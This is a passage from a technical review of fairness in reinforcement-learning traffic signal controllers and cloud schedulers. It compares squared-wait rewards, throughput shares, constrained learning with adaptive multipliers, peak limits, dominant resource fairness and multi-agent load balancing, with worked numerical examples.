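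To act on such a reward, the agent has to observe waiting times as well as queues. Raeis and Leon-Garcia give it the queue length on each approach, the sum of the waits on each approach, and the current phase. The sum is enough because the penalty at any moment is linear in d. Two cars that have each waited 10 seconds add a penalty of 78 in that second, the same as two cars that have waited 1 and 19 seconds. The squared term arises only when these penalties are added up over time.

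A signal can estimate these sums without tracking individual cars, since each second of red adds one car-second for every car in the queue. But the published procedure resets the count whenever the phase changes, so cars that fail to get through on one green lose credit for the time they have already waited. On a congested road, these may be the cars that have waited longest.

### A guaranteed share for each road

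Raeis and Leon-Garcia also propose a second kind of fairness, between conflicting traffic flows instead of individual cars. It comes from computer networks, where a link can promise each stream of data a share of its capacity in proportion to a weight. At an intersection, the ideal would be

T_NS / φ_NS = T_WE / φ_WE

over any period when both roads have traffic. T is the number of cars that get through in each direction, north-south or west-east, and φ is the weight of that direction. A signal can't achieve this exactly, because it serves only one road at a time and must hold each green for some seconds. The controller instead keeps a running total δ of the difference between the two sides, and its reward is minus the total queue, minus β|δ|.

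In the test, the main road has a weight of 1.5 and the side road a weight of 1, roughly in line with average demand. If 30 cars have crossed on the main road and 26 on the side road, δ is 26 − 30/1.5 = 6. With β set to 0.01, the agent is penalised 0.06 per step until it restores the balance. The running total stops changing when either road has no cars within 40 metres, so a road does not build up credit for green time it could not have used.

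The throughput rule protects a road's share, which doesn't always protect drivers from long waits. When traffic surges on the side road, a squared-wait reward would give that road more green time because more people are waiting there. The throughput rule holds the side road to its share so that the main road keeps its usual flow. Raeis and Leon-Garcia argue that the rule still helps individuals, since a flow with a guaranteed share can't starve.

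### One intersection against two hand-written rules

They tested both designs in SUMO at one four-way intersection with two phases, so the tests involved no cooperation between signals. They compared the designs with max-pressure control and self-organising traffic lights. The latter change phase only when the minimum green time has passed, enough cars are waiting at the red, and the number of cars approaching the green is within a set range.

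In the squared-wait experiments, cars arrived steadily on the main road and in bursts on the side road. During training, α = 2 gave lower maximum and 95th-percentile waits than α = 0. On the test data, the α = 2 controller had the shortest maximum wait on the main road and tied with max-pressure for the shortest on the side road. Self-organising lights let more main-road cars through without waiting, but some drivers waited much longer, particularly on the side road. One would expect this from a rule that reacts only once a minimum number of cars are waiting.

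In the other test, traffic on the side road rose from 0.1 to 0.25 cars a second in each direction for 500 seconds out of every 2,000, exceeding the main road's 0.2. Under both hand-written rules, the main road's throughput fluctuated with the side road's demand. The throughput-based controller kept the main road's throughput stable and had lower average waits on both roads. This test did not include the squared-wait controller, so the two ideas of fairness were never compared on the same traffic.

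Beating max-pressure at one intersection is weak evidence that a controller will work well on a street with several signals. *FairSCOSCA* compares hand-written controllers in a simulation of five signals on an arterial road in Esslingen, Germany, calibrated to real demand. The longest delay averaged 1,247 seconds under max-pressure and 878 seconds under an imitation of SCOOTS and SCATS, two adaptive systems that many cities already use. Both figures varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 572 and 323 seconds, but max-pressure also had a higher average delay and less equal delays. A learned controller that beats max-pressure may therefore still be no better than the systems already in use.

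### How many drivers should stop for one

A squared penalty can make many people wait for the sake of a few. Suppose a lone driver has already waited 120 seconds, and the signal can either keep that driver there for another 13 seconds or stop a group of main-road cars for 13 seconds each. With α = 2, the driver's extra wait adds a penalty of 13 + 2 × (133² − 120²) = 6,591, and each main-road car adds 13 + 2 × 13² = 351. The agent would stop up to 18 cars, adding up to 234 car-seconds of delay to save the lone driver 13 seconds.

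The usual reply is that α determines how many cars the agent will stop to spare the lone driver. At α = 0.01 the same agent would stop no more than three, and at α = 0 stopping the lone driver would count the same as stopping one other driver. A city that finds 18 too many can lower α. The penalty also protects the main-road drivers, because their waits are squared too. If the signal keeps interrupting a main road close to capacity, the queue there grows and soon adds more to the penalty than the side road does.

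This reply is sound as far as it goes, but α is awkward to tune. The squared part of a car's penalty overtakes the linear part once the wait exceeds 1/α seconds, which is half a second at α = 2 and 100 seconds at α = 0.01. Raising α from 2 to infinity would move the limit in the example only from 18 cars to 19. The two values that Raeis and Leon-Garcia compare, 0 and 2, are therefore almost at opposite ends of the scale, and they report no results for the compromises in between that a traffic engineer would want to consider.

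### Thresholds, tails and the longest wait

Other designs set a limit, in seconds, on acceptable waiting. *FELight* (2024) adds a penalty only when a wait exceeds a threshold, so the agent can focus on efficiency as long as nobody waits too long. To make better use of limited traffic data, it also generates hypothetical experiences of what might have happened under other actions and trains the network to extract informative features from raw observations. On real traffic datasets, the method gave relatively fairer control without loss of performance.

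*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026) describes a controller that favours buses, which can leave cars on crossing streets with long delays. At each step, it averages the delays of the most delayed tenth of the other vehicles, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk. If this average exceeds 120 seconds, the controller receives a penalty equal to a quarter of the excess. For example, if 50 cars are present and the five longest delays average 160 seconds, the penalty is 10.

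The same controller shows how to avoid a fixed exchange rate. It takes the relative weight of buses and other traffic as an input, so an operator can change that weight after training. With the squared-wait reward, α could also be an input, though the agent would need training across a range of values.

One can also penalise the longest wait directly. *FairSCOSCA* credits this measure to a 2020 method by Li and colleagues that put fairness ahead of efficiency. Used alone, the maximum leaves out every other wait. It ranks waits of 50, 50, 50 and 59 seconds above waits of 5, 5, 5 and 60. The squared penalty with α = 2 reverses that order, giving them penalties of about 22,200 and 7,400. Penalising only the maximum also gives an agent little to learn from, since most decisions do not affect the car that has waited longest. The agents trained on the group's minimum in Jiang and Lu's game had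 much the same problem.

*DeCoR* (Poudel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the other road users by multiplying the longest wait by the total queue. Suppose one car on a side road competes with nine on the main road, where the longest wait is 20 seconds. Serving the nine leaves a score equal to the lone car's wait in seconds, while serving the lone car leaves 9 × 20 = 180. The lone car therefore goes first once it has waited more than three minutes. *DeCoR* calculates this product separately for vehicles and pedestrians, and puts it into an exponential so that the worst moments dominate the reward.

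The tests used a simulated 750-metre street on an American university campus, with one intersection and several signalised crosswalks. Only the reward changed between tests. The figures are reductions in waiting time relative to the plain product, averaged over ten runs.

| Penalty | Vehicles, total wait | Vehicles, longest wait | Pedestrians, total wait | Pedestrians, longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
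| Rising linearly | 50.3% | 21.6% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Rising exponentially | 54.6% | 31.8% | 15.1% | 17.8% |

Total waits fell along with the longest ones, so the harsher penalty helped road users in general here. But the street carried only 202 vehicles and 2,223 pedestrians an hour, and with so few cars to serve, a signal can easily give green time to one that has waited a long time. The test also needed no cooperation between agents, because a single policy sets all the signals. With four crosswalks, that policy chooses from only 4 × 2⁴ = 64 combinations.

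Other designs focus on differences between users. In *Fair and Efficient Traffic Light Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) train a DQN at a single intersection to reduce differences between drivers' waits while keeping throughput high. They report a better Jain's index, among other measures.

*FIT* (2021) draws on proportional fair scheduling in mobile networks, in which a base station serves the user whose attainable data rate is highest relative to the average rate that user has received. A user who has received little data has a low average and so gains priority. *FIT* is meant to give priority in the same way to lanes that have been kept waiting.

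*FairLight* (2023) bases its fairness index on user satisfaction. According to *FairSCOSCA*, it measures fairness by the standard deviation, across drivers, of delay as a share of travel time. A minute's delay therefore counts as 0.5 on a two-minute trip but 0.1 on a ten-minute one. The controller chooses how long each green lasts instead of deciding again every few seconds. On standard benchmarks, the method improved fairness and average travel time, and it learned faster than competing methods. *FairLight* and *FELight* both introduce new rewards, actions and learning methods, but no new way for signals to cooperate.

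### From a reward term to a limit

In *Fairness-aware multi-agent reinforcement learning and visual perception for adaptive traffic signal control*, Fang, Zhao and Zhang (2024) make the signals cooperate. They adapt a multi-agent version of PPO to a value function that combines throughput with fairness. The agents get their traffic data from cameras. A graph attention network condenses this data, learning how much weight to give each neighbouring intersection. In simulations of Jinan in China and of an artificial road network, the method improved fairness while keeping traffic moving.

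A year later, Fang and Zhang co-wrote *Vehicle-Level Fairness-Oriented Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the reward for fairness with a limit on the longest wait. The team reasons that a city only needs to keep waits within bounds, not maximise fairness, and looks for the most efficient joint policy that respects the limit.

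During training, a central critic estimates both average efficiency and the longest wait across the network. All intersections then share one policy network and act on local information. The method handles the limit on waits by subtracting a multiple of the excess wait from the objective. In the standard form of this technique, the multiplier rises while waits exceed the limit and falls once they meet it, so training sets the trade-off between average efficiency and long waits, which an engineer would otherwise have to guess.

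Liu and colleagues report fairer waits than the best earlier methods, while maintaining average efficiency, in two real-world networks and one synthetic one. A limit in seconds is also much easier for a city council to discuss than a value of α. But the limit gives the agents no reason to shorten a wait that is just under it.

### Delay that moves to the next signal

An agent penalised only for waits on its own approaches can look fair by moving delay to the next signal. Suppose ten cars have each waited 40 seconds on a side road. With α = 2, they add 1,590 per second to the first signal's penalty. The signal turns green, and the cars drive 200 metres before stopping at the next red light. The second signal counts their wait from zero, so they add only 30 to its penalty in the first second. The combined penalty per second has fallen by 98%, although all ten cars are still waiting. If the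 short road between the signals fills up, the queue can also block other traffic at the first intersection.

Rewarding both agents on the sum of their penalties would not be enough, because the sum also falls. The problem is that each car's clock restarts. If the clock kept running, the ten cars would add 1,630 a second to the second signal's penalty from the start, and moving them on would not reduce the total unless they could keep going.

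Counting delay from earlier intersections disadvantages people on side streets, because cars on the main road accumulate delay at each signal and then outrank the cars waiting to cross. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of seven signals on North Avenue in Atlanta, therefore leaves earlier delay out of the reward and penalises each agent only for delay on its own approaches.

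The choice matters a lot once waits are squared. If a driver stops for 30 seconds at each of four signals, the squared waits add up to 4 × 30² = 3,600, the same as for a driver who waits 60 seconds at one. With a running clock, the first driver's squared wait is 120² = 14,400. Treating the two drivers alike is reasonable if fairness is judged at each red light, but the running clock makes more sense if it is judged over the whole trip.

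Signals can also learn to account for delay at nearby intersections. Minimising travel time at each intersection separately does not necessarily minimise it across the network, because the agents' strategies conflict. *FGLight* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the upper level of each agent two critics, one for travel time at its own intersection and one for travel time in its neighbourhood, and trains the policy on the first advantage plus a weighted share of the second. An agent that sends cars into a full road then loses some of its reward. This discourages agents from shifting delay to their neighbours, but it does not protect any particular driver from a long wait, because the aim is a low average travel time.

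In *STMARL* (2019), agents learn how much attention to give one another, and one learned to give more to a downstream neighbour whose traffic could spill back into its own intersection. The study measures fairness by the standard deviation of travel times. This measure also depends on trip length, since a driver who crosses ten intersections takes longer than one who crosses two, even if the signals treat both fairly.

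### Waiting terms in an irregular network

Waiting penalties are harder to use in a real street plan than in a regular grid. Pei, Borger and colleagues (2026) used both in *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control*. Every intersection has its own agent, which also receives traffic counts from its neighbours but is rewarded only for its own lanes. In a grid of 25 identical intersections, each agent is penalised every five seconds for the queue on each lane plus 0.2 times the waiting time there. Pei and colleagues include the waiting term so that a few vehicles can't wait indefinitely. As in Raeis and Leon-Garcia's reward, the agent is penalised for the whole accumulated wait each time, so the total penalty for a lone car grows with the square of its wait. The balance between the two terms corresponds to an α of about 0.07.

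For a simulated part of Monaco, they removed waiting times from both the reward and the agents' observations, and penalised queues alone. They explain that, because roads there differ in length and capacity, waiting times made the rewards vary so much that coordination could become unstable. For agents using PPO, retraining on difficult traffic patterns then cut average queues by 75% and queues under the worst demand pattern by 74%. But a driver alone on a side street in this simulation has no more protection than the driver in the first section's example.

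Penalties that grow without limit are prone to this kind of instability. With α = 2, a single car stuck for five minutes adds 1,199 to the squared-wait penalty every second, as much as 400 cars that have just stopped. If congestion elsewhere is holding the car in place, the agent receives this penalty whatever it does, and the effect of its own decisions is hard to detect. Raeis and Leon-Garcia had to end training episodes early when queues passed 100 vehicles, because an untrained agent could not recover from such congestion.

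A penalty on unequal queues avoids the problem. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, the agents are robot vehicles that decide whether to enter an intersection without signals, and each loses reward in proportion to the variance of the queues on its eight approaches. If queue lengths are scaled between 0 and 1, that variance cannot exceed 0.25. In a simulation of 18 intersections in Colorado Springs where 90% of vehicles were robots, the longest period of starvation was 139.5 seconds. That was 63% shorter than under an earlier learned controller without a fairness term and 72% shorter than under conventional signals. With conventional signals, at least one approach was starved for all 500 seconds measured.

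The new agents also received warnings of possible collisions, which the earlier controller lacked, so the fairness term may not explain all of the improvement. The squared wait was designed to penalise long waits more heavily, but a bounded penalty on queues does not, since a lone car adds no more to the variance after five minutes than after five seconds. These agents still have an incentive to move because each is rewarded for clearing its own queue, based on how long that queue has waited. A traffic signal has no queue of its own, so it would need a separate term for waiting time.

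## Enforcing fairness through fixed rules and constraints

A controller trained with a penalty for long waits will still keep a driver waiting whenever enough other people gain from it. The alternative is to make fairness a limit that holds no matter how much others would gain. Cloud platforms and traffic signals both have hand-written rules of this kind, and researchers have more recently tried to train agents to respect such limits.

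### Dominant resource fairness

When customers share only processors, max-min fairness works well as a fixed rule. Each of n customers can count on 1/n of the processors, and nobody gains by asking for more than they need. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extended the rule to customers who need several resources in different proportions. On a Facebook cluster of 2,000 machines in October 2010, for example, most tasks needed about two processors and 2 GB of memory, but some relied heavily on processors and others on memory.

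A customer's dominant resource is the one they hold the largest fraction of, and that fraction is their dominant share. The rule applies max-min fairness to the dominant shares. In practice, whenever there is room, the scheduler starts a task for the customer with the smallest dominant share.

In the standard example, two customers share 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of the memory-heavy customer's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory. Each of the processor-heavy customer's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, which is 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory. If the memory-heavy customer wins the opening tie, the scheduler proceeds as follows.

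| Starts a task for | Memory-heavy customer's dominant share | Processor-heavy customer's dominant share | Processors left | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-heavy | 2/9 | 0 | 8 | 14 GB |
| Processor-heavy | 2/9 | 1/3 | 5 | 13 GB |
| Memory-heavy | 4/9 | 1/3 | 4 | 9 GB |
| Processor-heavy | 4/9 | 2/3 | 1 | 8 GB |
| Memory-heavy | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 4 GB |

The memory-heavy customer runs three tasks and the processor-heavy customer two, and each has a dominant share of two thirds. The remaining 4 GB of memory stay idle because all the processors are in use.

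### What customers can rely on, and how they cheat

Under this rule, each of the n customers does at least as well as it would with a private cluster 1/n the size, a property called the sharing incentive. With half of the example cluster, or 4.5 processors and 9 GB, the memory-heavy customer could run 2.25 tasks and the processor-heavy one 1.5, counting fractions of tasks. By sharing the full cluster, they run three and two.

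Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Ghodsi and colleagues consider a rule that equalises the sum of each customer's shares of the different resources. Suppose two customers share a cluster with 70 processors and 70 GB of memory. One needs 2 processors and 2 GB per task, and the other needs 1 processor and 2 GB. The first then gets 43% of both the processors and the memory, and would be better off alone with half the cluster.

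Dominant resource fairness is also envy-free, meaning no customer would prefer another's allocation. The processor-heavy customer could run only one task on the other's 3 processors and 12 GB, and the memory-heavy customer could run only half a task on the other's 6 processors and 2 GB.

The third property, strategy-proofness, means that customers cannot gain by misstating their needs. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a real case in which a search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, say, 80% of the time. Users then ran loops that did nothing but use processor time.

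A learned allocator's design guarantees none of these properties, and strategy-proofness is the easiest to lose. Suppose an agent learns to maximise proportional fairness, the product of the two customers' task counts, on the example cluster. At best it finds an allocation of about 4.09 tasks for the memory-heavy customer and 1.64 for the processor-heavy one. Ghodsi and colleagues reach the same allocation by giving each customer half of everything and letting them trade in a perfect market. This allocation uses all the memory, but a customer can gain by lying. If the processor-heavy customer claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, it gets 1.8 tasks. Under dominant resource fairness, the same lie doesn't change the allocation, and the customer still runs two tasks.

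Training on utilisation is riskier still. Take a cluster with 100 processors and 100 GB of memory, and two customers whose tasks each need 1 processor and 2 GB. Memory limits the cluster to 50 tasks, so half the processors stay idle however the tasks are divided. If one customer claims to need 2 processors per task, giving that customer everything appears to use the whole cluster. A scheduler that maximises utilisation therefore favours the customer who lied, and an agent that learned from stated needs would be rewarded for doing the same. The honest customer could end up with nothing, which would violate both the sharing incentive and freedom from envy. Measuring actual use is safer than trusting requests, though the idle loops at the search company would distort that measurement too.

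The fixed rule also has limits. It assumes that each customer needs resources in fixed proportions, and the proofs treat resources as divisible. Adding machines can also reduce some customers' allocations. Ghodsi and colleagues say that no rule can prevent this while keeping both the sharing incentive and Pareto efficiency. They left open how to pack tasks onto machines for high utilisation. A learning agent would be well suited to this, choosing the machine once the rule determines whose task runs next.

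### A longest permitted red

The nearest equivalents at a traffic signal are a fixed phase order and a maximum red time. Suppose a signal has four phases, a maximum green of 45 seconds and 3 seconds of yellow at each change. In a fixed order, a movement that has green in only one phase waits through three other greens and four changes, so its red lasts at most 3 × 45 + 4 × 3 = 147 seconds.

Many learned controllers choose phases in any order, so a maximum green time does not limit how long a red lasts. A controller could alternate between two main-road phases forever, giving neither more than 45 seconds of green at a time, while a car on the side road waits.

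Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, add two limits that close this gap. Besides a maximum green time, they limit how many consecutive phase changes can skip the same phase, and how many can skip the same light. At the four-phase signal, allowing each light two consecutive skips forces the phases into a fixed order, while allowing three leaves the controller some choice and raises the longest possible red to 195 seconds. The limits also have to be feasible. The study's intersections have eight phases, and no order of eight phases can keep every phase below six skips.

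The simplest way to enforce limits like these is to remove forbidden phases from the controller's choices, so the limits hold from the start of training. *SafeLight*, a method designed to prevent collisions, takes a similar approach to enforcing road safety standards on learned signal controllers.

But a limit on red time does not cap a driver's wait. If thirty cars are queuing and each green lets ten through, the last driver waits through three reds, or more than seven minutes at 147 seconds each.

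### A penalty that adjusts itself

Removing phases cannot enforce a limit on waiting, because waits also depend on how much traffic arrives. Constrained reinforcement learning addresses limits on outcomes. The agents' task becomes to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected return of policy π, J_c is an expected cost, such as the number of overlong waits, and d is the limit. The usual method, which Liu and colleagues apply to the longest wait, turns this into a single objective, the Lagrangian:

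L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price of a unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price with step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d))

Suppose a city allows an average of 10 overlong waits an hour at a signal. The reward is the negative of the total delay in vehicle-minutes, λ starts at zero, and η is 0.05. Four rounds of training might go like this.

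| Round | Overlong waits per hour | Excess over the limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 0 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 |
| 2 | 22 | 12 | 1.0 + 0.05 × 12 = 1.6 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 1.6 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.7 |
| 4 | 6 | −4 | 1.7 − 0.05 × 4 = 1.5 |

After the third round, the agent will add up to 1.7 vehicle-minutes of delay to prevent one overlong wait. This maximum then falls because the signal is doing better than the limit requires.

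Satheesh and Powell tested an adjustable multiplier on 12 intersections in Jinan, 16 in Hangzhou and 48 in New York, using real traffic data in CityFlow. They trained their agents with a multi-agent version of PPO and compared it with three methods that used a fixed penalty for the same violations. They also trained a separate network to predict the cost, because early estimates can be badly wrong and push the multiplier in the wrong direction. *Constrained traffic signal control under competing public transport priority requests* also uses a cost estimator, for signals that must respect several operating limits while buses and trams compete for priority.

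Satheesh and Powell report that, with one limit applied at a time, their method earned rewards 10% to 13% higher on average than the other methods, with fewer violations in almost every case. When all three limits applied at once, its reward was only 0.2% higher than that of independent PPO agents, and it still had fewer violations but did not eliminate them.

The cost in this study is the share of lights or phases in violation, averaged over all intersections. The New York network has 48 × 12 = 576 lights, so one light that stays red forever adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the average. The average could therefore stay well within its limit while one traffic movement gets little or no green time. Satheesh and Powell acknowledge that their single network-wide cost cannot correct violations by individual agents.

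### Average limits and peak limits

A limit on an average can also allow occasional extreme values. Suppose red lights on a side road must average no more than 60 seconds. Nine red lights of 30 seconds and one of 330 average exactly 60, so they meet the limit, but someone may have waited five and a half minutes. A limit of 120 seconds on each red light would rule out the long one.

*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for MDPs with Peak Constraints* (2020) formally distinguishes peak constraints, which must hold at every step, from average constraints, which must hold only over an episode as a whole. It also notes that the best policy under an average constraint may need to choose actions at random, whereas under peak constraints there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic. An average constraint can therefore favour a controller that occasionally violates the desired bound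 at random. A chance constraint falls between the two. It caps the probability of a violation and suits cloud platforms that promise more capacity than they have.

Peak limits are harder to train for. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) uses a separate multiplier for each step, because a single multiplier for the whole episode would let good steps offset bad ones. *DePAint* (2023), a method for fully decentralised agents, uses a single constraint that requires the average of a measure to stay above a threshold. Each breach of the peak limit subtracts M from this measure, where M is larger than any surplus the agents could build up.

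One breach is then enough to violate the average constraint in a single undiscounted episode. But the constraint applies to an expected, discounted sum, so a breach in one episode out of a thousand subtracts only a thousandth of M on average, and with γ = 0.99 a breach at step 500 counts for less than 1% of M. An engineer can choose a larger M, but the constraint would still limit only the expected sum.

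*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that peak constraints are hard to evaluate because they depend on future states. It too replaces the true peak with an expected one, and the two are equivalent only if nothing about the future is random. Traffic is random, so a signal trained this way may still exceed the limit.

### FAirLight

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Fair and Environmentally Efficient Traffic Signal Controllers* (Haydari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) combines a peak limit and an average limit in a controller called FAirLight. The peak limit is for fairness, and under it no direction should have a green light for more than 45 seconds. Under the average limit, carbon dioxide emissions should stay below the amount that a regression predicts for the number of vehicles present. Both limits were stricter in training than in the test, to leave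 a margin. The agents learned to keep green lights under 35 seconds and emissions 10% below the prediction.

In *Towards Efficient and Secure Intelligent Transportation Services* (Haydari, 2024), the reward penalises delay and stops. Each agent uses soft actor-critic, a method that also rewards some randomness in the policy, with one critic for the reward and another for the cost. In the network, the agents learn how much attention to give neighbouring intersections. When a green runs too long, training adds a penalty to both the reward and the cost. The "peak" limit is therefore still a penalty, and an agent can let a green run too long if the gain is large enough.

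The tests used CityFlow with one synthetic intersection and with a grid of 16 intersections in Hangzhou. The figures are averages over the last 100 one-hour episodes.

| Controller | Travel time, one signal | Green violations, one signal | Travel time, Hangzhou | Green violations, Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pressure | 392 s | 0 | 407 s | 11,572 |
| DQN | 161 s | 24 | 356 s | 4,892 |
| CoLight (attention to neighbours) | – | – | 342 s | 4,031 |
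| Soft actor-critic, no limits | 166 s | 41 | 342 s | 1,266 |
| FAirLight | 156 s | 5 | 338 s | 277 |

FAirLight had 79% fewer green violations than the next-best learned controller at the single signal and 78% fewer in Hangzhou, and its travel times were slightly shorter. At the single signal, max-pressure never violated the limit, even though it wasn't trained to meet it, but its travel times were more than twice as long.

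The violation counts must be totals of time steps over the limit rather than of overlong greens. Sixteen signals can have at most 16 × 3,600/45 = 1,280 greens of 45 seconds or more in an hour, and several of the Hangzhou counts are far above that. The totals don't show how long each overrun lasted, so FAirLight's 277 could mean many slight overruns or a few greens that lasted several minutes, which would keep drivers at the red light waiting much longer.

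The limit on emissions had less effect. In Hangzhou, FAirLight's total emissions were about 5% lower than those of the same learner without limits, but emission violations fell only from 1,116 to 1,084. The plain DQN had fewer violations, at 980, even though its total emissions were higher.

A more basic problem is that FAirLight chooses freely among four phases and has no limit on red time. A controller that never gave left turns a green light could still have zero green violations, and Haydari does not report the longest wait. The agents learned to shorten long greens, which probably helps drivers on the other roads but does not guarantee any of them a green light.

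### An adaptive multiplier in a team

Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, apply an adaptive multiplier directly to a fairness index. They tested it on a simulation in which three hospital workers with different skills have to resuscitate a patient, not on traffic signals or clouds. Fairness means sharing the work, so Jain's index of the tasks each worker has completed must be at least τ, a threshold the user chooses. When the index is below τ, the multiplier rises by 0.01 times the estimated shortfall, until it reaches a maximum of 20.

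The comparison was with agents that had a fixed fairness penalty or none. The results are averages over five training runs.

| Agents | Success rate | Multiplier | Jain's index | Episodes that met the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 83% | 0 | 0.33 | – |
| Fixed penalty | 87% | 10 | 0.43 | – |
| Larger fixed penalty | 90% | 30 | 0.47 | – |
| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.55 | 93% | 3.6 | 0.60 | 100% |
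| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.65 | 90% | 5.6 | 0.64 | 100% |
| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.75 | 90% | 7.4 | 0.67 | 99% |
| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.85 | 86% | 20.0 | 0.93 | 99% |

The multiplier rose as the threshold became stricter, as intended. The agents shared the work far more evenly than those with fixed penalties and were only slightly less successful. Without a fairness term, the index was 0.33, the lowest possible for three workers, which means one of them did nearly all the work.

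The last column should be treated with caution because it conflicts with the reported average of 0.67. If 99% of episodes reached 0.75, the average would be at least about 0.75, so the two columns cannot describe the same measurements of the same episodes. The row for τ = 0.65 has a smaller discrepancy of the same kind.

At τ = 0.85, the multiplier ended at its maximum in every run, even though the average index was well above the threshold. This may be because the constraint is summed over the whole episode and gives the most weight to early steps, when the index has to be low. After the first completed task, the workloads are 1, 0 and 0, so the index is 1/3, and it cannot exceed 2/3 until all three workers have completed a task. Part of the shortfall is therefore unavoidable, and it keeps pushing the multiplier up however fairly the episode ends. Waiting times at a signal would cause the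 same problem, since the first cars to arrive always make them look unequal.

Ekpo and colleagues prove that the workloads meeting the threshold form a convex set, one without dents or holes. Their theorem about the multiplier also requires the expected reward to be concave, and the constraint convex, in the policy's parameters. They concede that neural networks generally violate this assumption, so only the experiments provide evidence that the agents respect the limit.

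### How far a guarantee reaches

Haydari considers forcing the signal to change once a green reaches its maximum length, but argues that an ideal agent should learn to respect the limit. One reason to agree is that a sudden override can cut off a platoon of cars that the agent was about to let through, but an agent trained with the override active can learn to plan around it. The override is also the better choice if the city has promised drivers the limit, since 277 violations an hour would break that promise.

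Hard rules and learned limits differ most outside the conditions of training. A rule that removes forbidden phases works the same way in normal traffic and after a football match. A learned limit depends on a multiplier that adjusts only after violations occur, so the agents must break the limit to learn it. AdaFair-MARL's agents needed about 600,000 steps, nearly half their training, before they met their thresholds almost every time. The multiplier usually stops changing once training ends, so if a closed bridge later doubles the traffic on a side road, the penalty weight on long waits there does not increase.

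Continuing to train on the street would let the multiplier adjust, but drivers would face waits over the limit until it did. When traffic exceeds capacity, a limit on waits may be impossible to meet. The multiplier then keeps rising unless it is capped, and at the cap it acts as a fixed penalty. The hard limit of 147 seconds on a red light still holds because it depends only on what the signal does, but drivers may need several green lights to get through.

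The two approaches therefore suit different guarantees. Satheesh and Powell train their agents to respect three limits, all on the signal's own actions, so software could enforce these outright and the multiplier could be used for waiting times. They propose something close to this for future work, with hard versions of the three limits and softer limits on the variation in waiting times or throughput.

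## Cooperative learning in cloud platforms

Dominant resource fairness is based on what each customer is owed, but researchers who train cooperating agents for cloud platforms mostly aim to keep the machines busy, cheap to run and safe from overload. They treat fairness as at most one goal among several. Gu and colleagues, for example, name fairness among users as an aim of job scheduling but leave it out of the goals they list for typical reward functions.

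Fairness also means different things in different systems. It can refer to customers' shares of resources, the platform's decisions on their requests, or the amount of work on each server, and a platform can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Agents that keep servers evenly loaded

*Agentic-Kube* (Hamzeh, 2026) trains three agents to place programs on the machines of a cluster run by Kubernetes, the most common software for this job. Each agent represents a goal rather than a location, and all three evaluate the same placement. The cost agent earns 1 for choosing a spot machine, which is cheap because the provider can take it back at any time. The fault-tolerance agent loses 1 if the machine already runs a copy of the same service, since a single failure would then stop both copies. The utilisation agent's reward is minus the variance of spare capacity across machines, so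 it learns to spread the load evenly.

The agents observe each machine's free processors and memory, its type and location, and which programs run on it. They train together with QMIX, a method related to the WQMIX tested on the nine intersections. In operation, each agent proposes a machine, and a vote decides among those with enough room. Hamzeh tested the system on a live cluster of eight machines and in simulations of up to 1,000, some based on workload records from Alibaba. Under a workload with a daily cycle, the system cut the rate at which copies of the same service shared a machine to 7.11%, 53% lower than under the standard Kubernetes scheduler.

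None of the three rewards concerns customers. The agents' inputs include how much processor time and memory a program needs and which service it belongs to, but not how long its owner has waited.

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Network Load Balancing in Data Center*, Yao, Ding and Clausen (2022) train agents for what they call fairness between servers. The agents are load balancers, which pass each incoming request to one of a data centre's servers. A data centre has several balancers in case one fails, and each observes only the requests it has handled, so a server that appears idle to one balancer may be busy with requests from another.

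Every quarter of a second, each agent gives every server a weight between 1 and 2 as an estimate of its speed. It bases the weights on the number of its own open connections to each server and on how long recent ones have lasted. A simple rule then sends each new request to the server with the lowest value of (open connections + 1)/weight, because a neural network would be too slow to decide on hundreds of requests a second. The reward is

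F = (l₁/l_max) × (l₂/l_max) × … × (lₙ/l_max)

where lⱼ is the time server j needs to finish its work and l_max is the longest of these times. Three servers that each need 4 seconds score 1. If they need 8, 2 and 2 seconds, they score 1 × ¼ × ¼, or about 0.06. Yao and colleagues chose this measure because maximising it also minimises the time until the last server finishes. The balancers cannot observe the remaining work, so they use the duration of recent connections instead.

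The researchers trained and tested the agents on physical machines, using two load balancers, seven servers and a replay of a day's Wikipedia traffic. The table shows completion times for Wikipedia pages as a percentage of those under the best hand-written rule, so lower is better. The cooperative agents trained centrally with QMIX on the average of their rewards, while each independent agent learned from its own reward.

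| Requests per second | Cooperative agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 519 | 94% | 125% |
| 691 | 88% | 185% |
| 697 | 48% | 80% |
| 796 | 125% | 103% |

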